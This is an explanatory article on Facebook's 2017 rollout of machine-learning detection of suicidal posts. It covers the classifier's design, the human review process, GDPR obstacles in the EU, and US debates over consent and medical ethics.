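# Guy Rosen's 2017 Announcement of Facebook's AI Detection of Suicidal Posts

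## What Rosen announced and how the system worked

On 27 November 2017 Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of product management, announced on the company's website that software which looks for signs of suicidal intent in users' posts and live videos would spread from the United States to most other countries. He said the expansion would exclude the European Union "at present". In *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time*, Rosen called the technique "proactive detection", meaning that the software finds a post before any user has reported it. The software then alerts a human reviewer at the company, who can send the author helpline numbers and other advice or, if the danger looks immediate, call the emergency services.

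Rosen joined Facebook in 2013, when it bought Onavo, an Israeli startup he had co-founded. He led work on user growth, then the company's efforts against abuse on its platforms, and in 2022 he became chief information security officer of Meta, Facebook's parent company. Calcalist's *Guy Rosen, Meta’s CISO and top Israeli executive, announces departure* reported that he told staff in June 2026 he was leaving after nearly 13 years. A month later, The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026) reported that Keren would succeed him. According to the Israeli news report *אחרי 13 שנה* (mako, 6 December 2026), Rosen is joining the board of Hello Heart, a company whose app uses AI to track blood pressure, cholesterol and medication.

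### From user reports to a US test

Facebook's earlier tools relied on users to notice that something was wrong. The original version, from 2011, required a worried friend to upload a link or screenshot to a special page. In 2015 the company began to let people flag a post from within the post itself, as The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time in *How Facebook plans to prevent suicides*. Jennifer Stuber, faculty director of the Seattle mental-health group Forefront and a consultant on the redesign, told the Monitor that the process used no machine learning. She added that many people in suicide prevention would have preferred software that flagged cries for help nobody had noticed. Facebook extended its reporting tools to users worldwide in June 2016, according to AFP's *Facebook rolls out suicide prevention to users worldwide* (2016).

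Live video made it harder for Facebook to keep relying on users' reports. Facebook launched live broadcasting in 2016, and some people used it to broadcast their suicides. Scientific American's *Can Facebook’s Machine-Learning Algorithms Accurately Predict Suicide?* describes how a 14-year-old girl in Miami did so in January 2017. A friend saw the broadcast and alerted the police, but help came too late. Soon afterwards, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that earlier reports might have prevented some of these deaths and that AI could provide a better approach. AFP's *Facebook trains artificial intelligence to spot suicidal signs* (2017) repeated the remark on the day of Rosen's announcement. Facebook said it had begun work on new tools before the Miami death, according to BBC's *Facebook artificial intelligence spots suicidal users*.

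Facebook began testing those tools in the United States in March 2017. In *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*, Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis described two uses of pattern recognition. If a post resembled posts that people had previously reported for suicide, the software made the option to report it under "suicide or self injury" more prominent. If a post looked very likely to contain suicidal thoughts, the software sent it, even if nobody had reported it, to Community Operations, the staff who review flagged or reported posts and decide what happens next. Eight months later, Rosen announced that Facebook would extend this proactive detection to other countries.

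In March, Facebook also announced that it was adding the reporting tools to Facebook Live. A viewer could report a stream during the broadcast and get advice on how to help, and the broadcaster would see options to contact a friend or a helpline. Facebook chose to leave such streams on air. Jennifer Guadagno, the project's lead researcher, told the BBC that experts had warned against ending them too early because that would keep viewers from reaching the person.

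### The November post and the case for it

By November, Facebook considered the test a success, and Rosen told Reuters that this was why the company was expanding the software to other countries (*How Facebook Plans to Use Artificial Intelligence to Help Prevent Suicide*, 2017). In the previous month, the software had led to more than 100 wellness checks, which are visits by police or other first responders to see whether someone is safe.

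Most of his post concerned proactive detection, which now covered written posts and live video. The software used the text of a post and the comments beneath it, where questions such as "Are you ok?" and "Can I help?" can be strong indicators. The company's examples for live streams were also comments. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, said in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that comments pleading with a broadcaster or telling them that people care are a strong signal for the software. Neither she nor Rosen described any analysis of the picture or sound, though Rosen wrote that the technology had in some instances identified videos that might otherwise have gone unreported.

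Facebook also used AI to rank the posts, videos and streams that users reported, so that reviewers reached the most urgent ones first. Rosen claimed that reports marked for immediate attention went on to local authorities twice as quickly as others. This ranking did not involve searching unreported material.

The remaining changes concerned the reviewers. Rosen promised more of them for reports of suicide and self-harm, though he gave no number. The 3,000 extra staff that Facebook had promised in May 2017 were to monitor videos and other content of every kind. Community Operations already had thousands of people, including specialists trained in suicide and self-harm. A new tool showed reviewers where comments, reactions and reports surged in a video, which could help them find the moment that had alarmed people in a long recording. Automation also brought up the contact details of the right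 first responders more quickly, which mattered because reviewers may have to call police in another country. Facebook told Reuters that it tried to have specialists available at any hour to call authorities in the local language.

Rosen's main argument, as he told the agency, was that "speed really matters." The company's engineers gave a fuller version three months later, in a technical post of February 2018 (Facebook, 2018). They wrote that friends and family are in the best position to know when someone is struggling, but never report many suicidal posts and report others too late. Software that scans everything could catch some of these posts. The engineers promised that people would keep making the decisions and that the software would never replace them. They said the aim was to connect a person in distress with people who care about them, which they described as one of the best ways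 to prevent suicide.

The gap is plausible, and the Miami case shows what can happen when an alarm comes late, but Facebook gave no estimate of how many suicidal posts go unreported. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested that once Facebook expanded its searches of users' conversations, people might wonder what else it would look for. Until then, Reuters noted, the public had known of only one such systematic search, for adults preying on children. Rosen declined to say whether Facebook was considering similar software for other purposes, such as detecting non-sexual crimes.

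### One post's path through the system

According to Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019), the software gave nearly every post in the countries where it ran a score between 0 and 1. A Facebook representative told the publication that 1 stood for the highest likelihood of "imminent harm". If the score was high enough, the post went to a Community Operations reviewer. It then followed the same route as a post reported by a friend, according to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (2018) by Catherine Card, a director of product management at the company.

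The first reviewer sees the post without its author's name. If the reviewer decides the author may be at risk, Facebook shows the author support options the next time they open the site. These include helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend, with suggested text for anyone who does not know how to begin.

If the danger seems imminent, the first reviewer passes the post to a more experienced team, whose members have worked in fields such as law enforcement and suicide hotlines and can see more information about the author. Daniel Reidenberg, a suicide-prevention expert who helped Facebook launch the program, told Business Insider that he had urged the company to look at people's profiles and past activity because he saw context as one of the only ways to judge risk accurately. The specialists then choose between sending support resources and calling emergency services. Davis told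 MPR News that software also gathers information about the person's location at this stage so that staff can reach the right responders. In the United States, the call usually goes to a local 911 center, and a wellness check may follow.

At least two people review a post flagged by the software before the police hear of it. How much protection this gives depends on the reviewers. *The Wall Street Journal*, in a 2017 review cited by Business Insider, had described Facebook's moderators as mostly contract workers with high turnover and little training in how to cope with disturbing content. Facebook responded that its first-stage reviewers received expert-developed training on suicide threats, but would not give details.

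Meta still describes much the same process in *Suicide prevention*, which covers Instagram as well as Facebook. Machine learning finds and ranks posts, staff review them, and serious cases go to emergency services.

### Teaching the classifier to tell a joke from a threat

The scoring program is a classifier, which scores an item by how closely it resembles labelled past examples. Facebook's engineers described the program in some detail in February 2018, and in September 2021 the company added a notice that their description might be out of date.

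The engineers had first tried a simpler approach, building rules around words and phrases that experts associated with suicide. The rules failed because people use the same words in different moods. The standard example within the company was a student's complaint: "I have so much homework I want to kill myself." A human reader sees at once that this is a joke, but a keyword rule can't distinguish it from a serious statement.

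Machine learning could combine many weak signals. The engineers trained the system on posts that friends and family had already reported. John Draper of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline told Scientific American that there were "tens of thousands" of these posts. Reviewers had assessed each one, and those they had confirmed as suicidal became the positive examples.

The classifier learned what a suicidal post does not look like from negative examples, which could have been almost any posts on Facebook. Card reported that the early model caught too many harmless posts to be a useful filter, and that the breakthrough came when the team used a much smaller collection of negative examples. These were posts, including many jokes about homework, that users had reported as possibly suicidal and reviewers had then rejected.

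An example with invented numbers shows why this helps. Suppose the phrase "kill myself" occurs in 30 of every 100 confirmed posts and one of every 10,000 ordinary posts. A classifier trained on those two groups will treat the phrase as close to conclusive, because it is 3,000 times as common in the confirmed group, and will give the homework joke a high score. If rejected reports replace the ordinary posts, the phrase might occur in 25 of every 100 of them, since it is often what worried a friend. The phrase then barely separates the groups, so the classifier has to rely on the surrounding words, and "homework" becomes informative.

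In March 2017, product manager Vanessa Callison-Burch claimed in the World Economic Forum's *Facebook is using machine learning to prevent suicide* (2017) that the AI was more accurate than the reports Facebook got from people. The software could be more accurate than the reports it learned from because it had also learned which of them reviewers rejected.

The labels record only what reviewers decided about a post, not what happened to its author afterwards. A score near 1 therefore means that a post closely resembles posts that reviewers took seriously. Reading the score as the probability of a suicide attempt, as the phrase "imminent harm" can lead people to do, would require data on outcomes, and the engineers mentioned none in their account of the training.

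### From words to a score

The first working version split each text into n-grams, which are fragments of varying length, and used linear regression to give each fragment a weight. Fragments much more common in confirmed posts got a positive weight, and those much more common in the negative examples got a negative one. The weights of the fragments in a new text determined its score. Facebook built one such model for the text of posts and another for comments.

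The system fed these two scores into a random forest, along with details such as the time of day, the day of the week, and whether the author had posted on their own timeline or a friend's. A random forest is a collection of decision trees. Each tree puts a post through a series of yes-or-no tests to reach an estimate, and the forest's output is the average of those estimates. Facebook included the time and day because experts had told it that the early morning hours and Sundays, with the working week ahead, can be common times for contemplating suicide.

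A toy version makes the arithmetic visible. Every weight, tree and threshold in it is invented. Each text starts at 0.30. In the post model, "kill myself" adds 0.25, "homework" subtracts 0.40, "can't do this anymore" adds 0.35 and "goodbye" adds 0.10. In the comment model, "lol" subtracts 0.20, "are you ok" adds 0.20 and "tell me where you are" adds 0.35. The forest has only three trees:

- Tree 1 gives 0.9 if the post score and the comment score both exceed 0.5, gives 0.5 if only the post score does, and otherwise gives 0.1.
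- Tree 2 gives 0.8 if the comment score exceeds 0.6, and otherwise 0.2.
- Tree 3 gives 0.7 if the post score exceeds 0.4 and the author wrote between midnight and 5 a.m., and otherwise 0.3.

A post with an average above 0.6 goes to a reviewer.

| Invented post | Post score | Comment score | Trees 1, 2, 3 | Average | Goes to review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So much homework I want to kill myself", 4 p.m.; comment: "lol" | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.20 | No |
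| "I can't do this anymore, goodbye", 3 a.m.; comments: "are you ok", "tell me where you are" | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.80 | Yes |
| The same post at 3 a.m. with no comments | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.47 | No |

A rule that searched for "kill myself" would have flagged the joke and missed the cry for help. The last row shows a weakness in relying on responses from friends and family. Facebook described their reports, and the comments on the reported posts, as its strongest signal that someone is at risk. When a person's friends do not respond, the classifier has less evidence, and the post is also the least likely to be reported. The real model could still have flagged such a post on its wording alone, but the engineers did not publish how often it did.

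### Neural networks and the 80/20 split

Facebook later added classifiers based on DeepText, its neural-network system for text. DeepText places words with similar meanings, such as "goodbye" and "farewell", close together in a mathematical space, whereas an n-gram model treats them as unrelated. Two of the new classifiers rescored the posts and the comments. Another scored comments one at a time, and the engineers trained it on comments from posts that reviewers had escalated for a possible visit in person. They had noticed that friends ask where the author is, or whether anyone has heard from them, under the most serious posts, but write things like "Call anytime" under less urgent ones.

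A post may have fifty comments, so the engineers summarized the comment scores for the random forest using the highest score, the mean, the median and two upper percentiles. The highest score captures a single very worried comment among dozens of mild ones, and the median indicates whether concern is widespread.

The older regression models and DeepText worked best together. In the best-performing classifier, text features accounted for 80 percent of the importance, and circumstantial features, such as the number of reactions, accounted for the other 20 percent. The text features include comments, so the author's own words account for less than 80 percent. These percentages describe the model as a whole. The balance can be quite different for a single post, as it was for the invented 3 a.m. post, where the hour and the lack of comments had opposite effects.

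Facebook ran a mix of classifiers to maximize recall, the share of true cases that the software catches. Higher recall usually lowers precision, the share of flagged posts that are true cases, so reviewers have to read more false positives. DeepText also had the potential to help in languages where the company had few examples, because it can represent words with the same meaning in two languages as nearby points, and what it learns in one language can then apply to the other. By January 2019 the system was scanning posts in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to Business Insider.

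Some researchers who commented on the March test doubted that Facebook could rely so heavily on text. Joseph Franklin, a psychologist at Florida State University who studies suicide risk, told Scientific American that text reveals little even to sophisticated software, because people write the same words for many different reasons. Facebook partly addressed this by also using comments and rejected reports, but neither solves a problem raised by Megan Moreno, a pediatrician at Seattle Children's Hospital. She and her colleagues had found that when Instagram blocked a hashtag about self-harm, new spellings and slang replaced it, and she expected machine learning to lag behind the way adolescents communicate. A classifier trained on old reports will have this delay, and engineers can shorten it only with new reports from friends who already know what the new words mean.

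## Why the system was kept out of the European Union

Rosen's post at first seemed to rule the European Union out for good. VICE News quoted him in November 2017 as writing, "This will eventually be available worldwide, except the EU", and the same words appear in WIRED's *Facebook's suicide alert tool isn't coming to the EU. Here's why*. In the version now on the company's website, Rosen excludes the EU only "at present" and writes that the software "will eventually be available worldwide", with no exception. There is no note of the change on the page, and it is unclear when the change was made. It may have been early, since a spokesperson was already telling VICE News that Facebook would not offer the tools in the region "at this time".

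Facebook did not give a legal reason. Its spokesperson said it was "a sensitive issue" and that the company had spoken to experts and others in Europe before deciding. Facebook gave WIRED a similar answer about local sensitivity and did not mention the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that would apply from May 2018.

Lawyers and reporters explained the legal obstacle. Ashley Winton, a partner at the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, told VICE News that any processing which concludes that someone has depression or another medical condition would require that person's explicit consent. The firm's summary linked this point to the older Data Protection Directive, which was still in force, so the obstacle did not begin with the GDPR.

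Tim Turner, a data-protection consultant, told WIRED that a wealthy company could make the system work under European law. He wondered whether Facebook was using a cause nobody could oppose to undermine the GDPR. Turner had no direct evidence of that motive, and Facebook's later efforts to launch in the EU count against it. But he also complained, fairly, that Facebook had not explained what it thought the legal problems were.

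Facebook had reason to expect trouble. In January 2013 Ireland's data-protection regulator was looking into a much smaller scheme, according to IAPP's *Commissioner to investigate suicide alert plan* (2013). The scheme let users who were worried by someone's posts share that person's details with Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity. The regulator asked what legal basis, "if any", allowed this. In 2014 Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned tweets for worrying phrases and alerted the author's followers. The charity withdrew it within days after a public backlash. WIRED reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, considered the app "unlikely to be compliant" with the law. Facebook's design avoided Radar's worst feature, that it could point bullies to a vulnerable person, but like Radar it scanned the posts of people who had not asked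 for it.

### Whether the law leaves room for the system

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires a company to have a lawful basis under Article 6 for any use of personal data. Article 9 also prohibits processing health data and other special-category data unless one of ten exceptions applies. A company that handles health data has to satisfy both articles.

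Article 9 does not obviously apply to a Facebook post, which is not a medical record. Paul Bernal, who taught IT law at the University of East Anglia, told WIRED that Facebook would create new sensitive data whenever it flagged someone as a suicide risk. Tara Hopkins, Instagram's public policy director in Europe, saw the problem in a later step. She said in the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* that a reviewer sometimes decides whether to send a user extra resources, and that regulators could consider this a "mental health assessment".

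A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, supports a broad reading of special-category data. According to FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary from the EU's fundamental-rights agency, the court held that tracking users' visits to other websites can count as processing such data if it allows health or other protected information to be revealed. The case did not concern suicide detection, but a score designed to identify suicidal people reveals more about their health than most website visits do.

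If Article 9 applies, explicit consent is the simplest way to satisfy it. Facebook could offer the scan as a setting, and Turner expected some people who know they are vulnerable to switch it on. Bernal stressed that users would have to consent to the scan itself, not only to the help that might follow. The software would therefore have to skip everyone who ignored the setting, including people who become suicidal for the first time and had no reason to look for it. Facebook could instead make consent a condition of having an account, but that consent might not be valid. The court ruled that users of a dominant social network can consent, but that its dominance is an important factor in judging whether they do so freely. The company has to prove that they do.

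The exception for "vital interests" applies only when a person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, not when they are able to consent but refuse. ICO's *Vital interests* gives the example of an employee who has collapsed from an allergic reaction, and whose employer tells the ambulance crew about their health. Facebook could perhaps argue that someone in an acute crisis is incapable of consenting, which might justify calling first responders. But that would not justify the scan that found the person, because the software has to score the posts of millions of others who are able to consent.

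The Court of Justice was also sceptical of vital interests as a lawful basis under Article 6. According to the summary of the ruling in Chambers' *Protection of natural persons with regard to the processing of personal data*, a commercial social network can't justify processing data by claiming to protect its users' lives in a purely abstract and preventive way, which comes close to describing a scan of everyone's posts.

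Article 9 also exempts data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the court limited this to data that the person had explicitly chosen to make accessible to an unlimited number of people, so a post shared only with friends would not qualify. Turner suggested that Facebook could rely on its "legitimate interest" in saving lives and let the public test its reasoning. Legitimate interest is a lawful basis under Article 6, but Article 9 has no equivalent for a company that processes health data. Turner was right that a lawful version was possible, but only his other suggestion, an opt-in system, would have satisfied both articles.

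The remaining exceptions in Article 9 allow processing for reasons of "substantial public interest" or public health. A company using either one does not have to ask each user, but it needs a basis in EU or national law, with specific safeguards for the people affected. These exceptions best fit the scanning of everyone's posts, but Facebook could not create the necessary law itself.

### The Irish regulator's objections

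Facebook relied on public-interest grounds when it took its plan to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator in the EU, in early 2019. The commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021) describes a tool that would monitor posts and interactions on Facebook and Instagram to identify users at risk and pass their details to police and voluntary organizations. During 2019 and 2020, the commission raised concerns about the plan, including its lawful basis and its safeguards for special-category data.

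Helen Dixon, who headed the regulator, said it was unclear what legal basis Facebook was using. In Newstalk's *Data Protection Commission intervened over school's rather extreme facial recognition plan*, she added that Facebook had not engaged with public health authorities. This was a serious gap because Facebook's case rested on the public interest, and those authorities were the obvious people to ask whether the public needed the service. The regulator suggested that Facebook consult them across Europe before going ahead. Facebook agreed and acknowledged that it had more work to do. The pandemic slowed the consultation, which was still under way when the report came out in February 2021.

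Facebook left the EU out in November 2017, six months before the GDPR applied and more than a year before it approached the Irish regulator with this plan, so it is wrong to say that the EU "banned" the system. The annual report lists the case under supervision, which means advising organizations before they launch a project, and mentions no order, fine or finding that the tool was illegal. In The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* (2021), Dixon described it as a project that needed more analysis, and thought Facebook had been "satisfied to accept that view".

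Facebook at first kept the system out of the European Union on its own judgment, and later because it had not resolved its regulator's concerns. The later decision was not entirely voluntary, because a company that launches over its regulator's objections risks an investigation and a fine.

### A partial version for the EU and a full one for the UK

In late 2020 Facebook proposed a narrower use of the software, and the regulator found no significant concerns as long as the sole purpose was content moderation. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced the result on 10 November. He explained in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020) that the software could now look for posts in the EU that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm. It would keep these posts out of places such as Explore, where Instagram recommends posts, and remove a post when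 it was very confident. It would not send them to reviewers. Hopkins confirmed that in the EU a person would assess a post only if another user had reported it.

Both versions scan posts that nobody has reported. The full system's results are used to judge whether a person is in danger, while the EU version's are used only to judge whether a post breaks a rule. By accepting the narrower version, the regulator indicated that its main concern was how Facebook used the results. This fits Hopkins's account of the legal problem better than Bernal's, under which the scan itself would be unlawful without consent.

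The EU version is weak as suicide prevention because it looks for posts that break the rules, and Facebook and Instagram allow people to say that they feel suicidal, partly so that friends can respond. The software therefore doesn't act on a post that only expresses suicidal feelings. A post that does break the rules may be removed without anyone checking on its author. In a testimonial published by Meta, Daniel Reidenberg, who helped launch the original program, says that when people share their pain and the post is then removed, "we've missed a chance to save someone's life."

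The UK had the same limited version until 14 April 2022, when an update was added to Mosseri's post. According to the update, after discussions with the Department of Health and Social Care and the ICO, the company had begun to send reviewers the posts that the software found in the UK, as it did everywhere else outside the EU.

Although the UK had left the EU by then, it had kept the GDPR in its own law, so the difference may come from national law but can't come from the text of Article 9. Bird & Bird's *The ICO publishes long awaited content moderation guidance*, a law firm's account of later British guidance, lists the safeguarding of "children and individuals at risk" among the public-interest conditions in the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. This is the kind of legal basis that Article 9 requires. In its update, the company did not name the basis it relied on, but it credited talks with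 a health ministry, and the Irish regulator had suggested consulting health authorities.

In his update, Mosseri said he hoped for similar progress in the EU "soon". As of March 2026, the post had no later news about the EU, and Meta now says only that the system gets help to people "in many countries". The full version is probably still unavailable in the EU, although Meta last addressed this explicitly in 2022.

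Meta's more recent dispute with European regulators concerns automated moderation in general. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on people. In 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, drafted guidelines that applied this rule to content moderation. Meta objected that they would require human review on an "operationally impossible scale". It raised the issue again in April 2026 with the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, according to the EDPS's *Meeting with Meta* (2026). A strict reading could cause a particular problem for suicide detection, because Article 22 may apply if software alone removes a post, and Article 9 may apply if a reviewer considers the author's state of mind.

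### Whether the exclusion costs lives

Techdirt's *Unintended Consequences Of EU's New Internet Privacy Rules* (2018) conceded that there was probably a strong case for keeping Facebook out of people's mental states, but questioned whether data protection mattered more than a suicidal person's life. It also doubted that the GDPR's drafters had considered such trade-offs. Article 9 suggests that they had, because it has separate exceptions for vital interests and public health. The drafters allowed for cases where health matters more than privacy, but they did not leave it to companies to decide which cases those were.

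Emer Higgins, a Fine Gael member of the Irish parliament, made a more modest argument after the regulator's report appeared. Higgins (2021), in *Higgins calls for greater balance between user mental health and privacy rights*, supported the right to privacy but wanted mental health to count equally. She said the feature had "the potential to be life-saving" and described it as a way to contact health authorities. The plan the regulator examined involved police and voluntary organizations instead, and many people who would welcome a call from a nurse would not want the police to visit.

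The best figure for what the EU might be missing comes from Mosseri, who said that between August and October 2020 the software detected more than 80 percent of the US accounts that the company escalated to local organizations and emergency services. The share of such cases missed in the EU may be smaller, because friends could report some of them without the software. For example, if the software finds 80 of every 100 escalated accounts, and friends would have reported 30 of those 80 a little later, then without the software the company would miss 50 cases and reach another 30 late. The number of resulting deaths would depend on how many of those people were in real danger and whether the intervention would have helped them.

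A full count should also include any harm the scanning does. Bernal told WIRED that many people with mental-health problems had seen Samaritans Radar as dangerous, often because of bad experiences with mental-health services, and that some had said they would leave Twitter over such monitoring. If people stop writing about their distress because they fear who might be alerted, their friends won't see the warning either.

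## Whether suicide detection is medicine and needs consent

The United States, where Facebook first ran the system, has no federal law that protects health data as broadly as the GDPR does. Critics there argued instead about what the rules should be, saying that a company searching for suicidal people among its users was doing something close to medicine and should accept the outside checks and seek the consent that medicine requires.

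In February 2019, Ian Barnett, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, and John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, published *Ethics, transparency, and public health* in a medical journal. They wrote that machine learning was advancing faster than the clinical evidence for it, but that rising suicide rates made new approaches urgent. According to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*, they praised Facebook's ambition but wanted the program to meet the standards of clinical research, with review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data it used. Torous doubted that the average user knew about the scanning. He had already called the system "black box medicine", as Advisory Board (2019) reported, because outsiders could not tell what it detected or whether the response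 suited the risk.

The program only partly resembled research, which US federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Facebook's engineers worked systematically, training models and comparing versions, but they published little that other researchers could use. The secrecy that critics disliked therefore made the program look more like an ordinary product than a study. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford University, described it better when he told CBS News it was "essentially, a public health screening program". Doctors evaluate screening programs before adopting them because a false alarm can harm a healthy person, and that reason applies whether or not anyone publishes the results.

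### Facebook's denial that it makes diagnoses

Facebook answered that finding suicidal posts is not collecting health data, because the technology does not measure a person's overall suicide risk or anything about their mental health. Dan Muriello, an engineer on the project, had said in Card's article, "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis."

On 29 September 2021 the company added a formal version of this denial to that article and to the technical post by Facebook's engineers. It wrote that the algorithms are meant to help find posts that may concern suicide or self-injury, and "are not intended to diagnose or treat" any illness, mental or otherwise. The wording resembles the US legal definition of a medical device, which depends partly on whether a product is intended for diagnosis or treatment. The company did not explain why it added the disclaimer.

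The denial is fair for the score, which measures how closely a post resembles earlier posts. It is less convincing for the system as a whole, because the reviewer who reads the post has to decide whether its author is at risk. That decision is not a diagnosis, but health care includes work other than diagnosis, such as a nurse using a questionnaire to pick out patients for a psychiatrist.

### Why US health law does not apply

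Mason Marks, then a law professor at Gonzaga University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (2019) that American law treats "medical suicide prediction", which uses patients' records, very differently from the similar practice of "social suicide prediction", which infers risk from online or consumer behaviour. Medical researchers had analysed the records of nearly 3 million patients in one study and of 5,167 adults at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in another. Such studies need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people for safety and ethics, and the researchers publish their methods. Even so, hospitals used the resulting models mainly for research, because they still made too many errors to guide treatment. Facebook had no patient records and no obligation to seek approval, and it was already using its predictions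 to send police to people's homes.

The main US health-privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to "covered entities" such as hospitals and health insurers. It protects a patient's remark about suicide in a hospital record but not the same remark on Facebook, because Facebook is not a covered entity. Magnus pointed out that the Common Rule, the federal policy protecting research participants, also leaves out most technology companies.

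Marks warned of several dangers from this gap. A hospital is not allowed to give an advertiser identifiable health information, but a company outside HIPAA could sell suicide predictions to a life insurer, which might then refuse to cover the people identified. The insurer is hypothetical, and Facebook says it never uses its predictions for advertising, but that promise does not give users a legal right.

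James Toomey, then a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, thought HIPAA-style rules would be a mistake. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, he pointed out that friends and relatives do not have to follow HIPAA when they call the police, and argued that Facebook should not have to either "for doing the same thing better". But HIPAA would not prevent the call. Prothro notes in *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence* (2025) that it already allows therapists to contact emergency services when someone's safety is under threat. Similar rules for Facebook would mostly restrict what the company did with the information afterwards, such as sharing it with advertisers, which is not a risk when a friend makes the call.

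Marks argues that false positives can harm the people flagged. Police who arrive expecting a suicidal person may be reluctant to leave without taking someone to hospital, even if they doubt the alarm. A doctor there may have the same doubts but hesitate to send the person home, for fear of a malpractice claim if the person later attempts suicide. The episode then enters the person's medical record, where it may lead another doctor to withhold strong painkillers. In some countries the person could also be prosecuted. When Marks wrote, attempting suicide in Singapore carried up to a year in prison, though Singapore has since repealed that law.

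Marks also raised a constitutional problem. American police normally need a warrant to enter a home, but they may enter without one if they reasonably believe someone inside is in immediate danger. He thought it might be unreasonable to base that belief on a prediction of unknown accuracy. In Facebook's system, the police act on a specialist's judgment and not on the score alone. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because Facebook has not published the specialists' criteria either.

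### Facebook's own account of the ethics

Marks complained that nobody independent had reviewed the program. Facebook had an internal ethics board, but the company decided which projects went before it. The staff who built the system did explain their reasoning in *Philosophy & Technology*. *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018) describes the ethical questions that arose in product decisions and how the team balanced competing values and interests.

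According to Kennedy and Ramirez's philosophical survey of the field, *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, one of those decisions was to protect privacy by leaving out signals tied to an individual user and using only attributes of the content. This limited surveillance, but it probably made the software somewhat less accurate, since a person's history can change the meaning of a post. The limit applied to the software but not to the specialists who handled the most serious cases.

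The article shows that the team took ethics seriously, but it does not answer Marks's complaint. Its authors were explaining choices they and their colleagues had made, whereas a review board can refuse permission.

### Consent and the missing opt-out

Kennedy and Ramirez note that Facebook gave users no way to opt out of the screening. Users who objected could only stop posting or leave. Meta's current page on suicide prevention does not mention a way to turn off the screening.

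Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, a group of public-health and legal scholars in Europe, made the fullest argument for consent in *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems in social media platforms* (2021). They wrote that users generally appeared to be unaware of the system, so accepting Facebook's terms could not count as informed agreement to it. They wanted an ethical review first, then explicit consent from users who had been told the purpose of the scan and how it worked. They added that consent in medicine is a continuing conversation rather than a single signature.

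They compared Facebook with a teacher who notices signs of abuse or mental illness in a pupil. A teacher has a duty to report abuse to the authorities, but should not start treating the child. They thought Facebook had gone beyond the teacher's role and was behaving like a mental-health provider by collecting data and acting on it. The comparison is more convincing than this conclusion, because Facebook sends helpline numbers and sometimes calls the emergency services, which is roughly what a teacher would do. Facebook differs from the teacher mainly in how it finds people, because a teacher does not read every pupil's letters.

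Toomey replied that asking for consent would defeat the purpose. He thought that people who declined monitoring were probably much more likely to be suicidal than people who accepted it, though he admitted that the evidence could go either way. He was responding to a draft in which Marks proposed that such programs be "opt-in only". In the published article, Marks asks instead for a clear chance to opt out and to delete the predictions.

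Those two proposals differ greatly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 users will write a suicidal post that no friend reports. If the scan is off by default and 5 percent of them have switched it on, the software can find at most 50 of them. If the scan is on by default and 20 percent have switched it off, the software can find up to 800. Toomey's concern still applies to the other 200, but it is a much weaker objection to an opt-out than to an opt-in.

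He also objected on principle, suggesting that opting out would amount to reserving a right to kill oneself without interference, and "that's not a right you have." But a user who opted out would be refusing only the software scan. Friends could still report the post, reviewers would still read the report, and anyone could still call the police.

Kennedy and Ramirez reject the common assumption that a wish to die always comes from mental illness and is therefore irrational. They give the example of a terminally ill patient who asks for a lethal dose of medication where the law allows it. Attitudes also differ between countries. In one survey they cite, South Korean students tended to think that suicide was predictable but that people had no right to prevent it. Kennedy and Ramirez conclude that predicting suicide is a poor task for an algorithm because it imposes one view of suicide on users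 everywhere. Their argument is strong against forced treatment but weaker against an initial offer of help, which leaves the decision with the person. Talking to them may also be the only way to distinguish a settled choice from a crisis.

### The precedent of Samaritans Radar

Toomey wrote that "no one thinks it's a violation of privacy or autonomy" to call the police when someone might hurt themselves. The public reaction to Samaritans Radar, the charity's short-lived 2014 Twitter app, shows that people can object to steps that come before such a call. They disliked who received the app's alerts and that it scanned people's tweets without their knowledge. To many it felt like surveillance, according to Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch*. People who used Twitter to discuss suicidal thoughts feared that strangers would interrupt their conversations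 with uninformed advice.

Facebook alerts its own staff instead, so only the objection to scanning applies to its system. Prothro compares Radar with a therapist's office, where patients know who is listening and are told at the start that the therapist may have to report a danger. Radar gave the people it monitored no such warning. Facebook announced its system publicly, but an announcement on a company website is much easier to miss than a therapist's warning.

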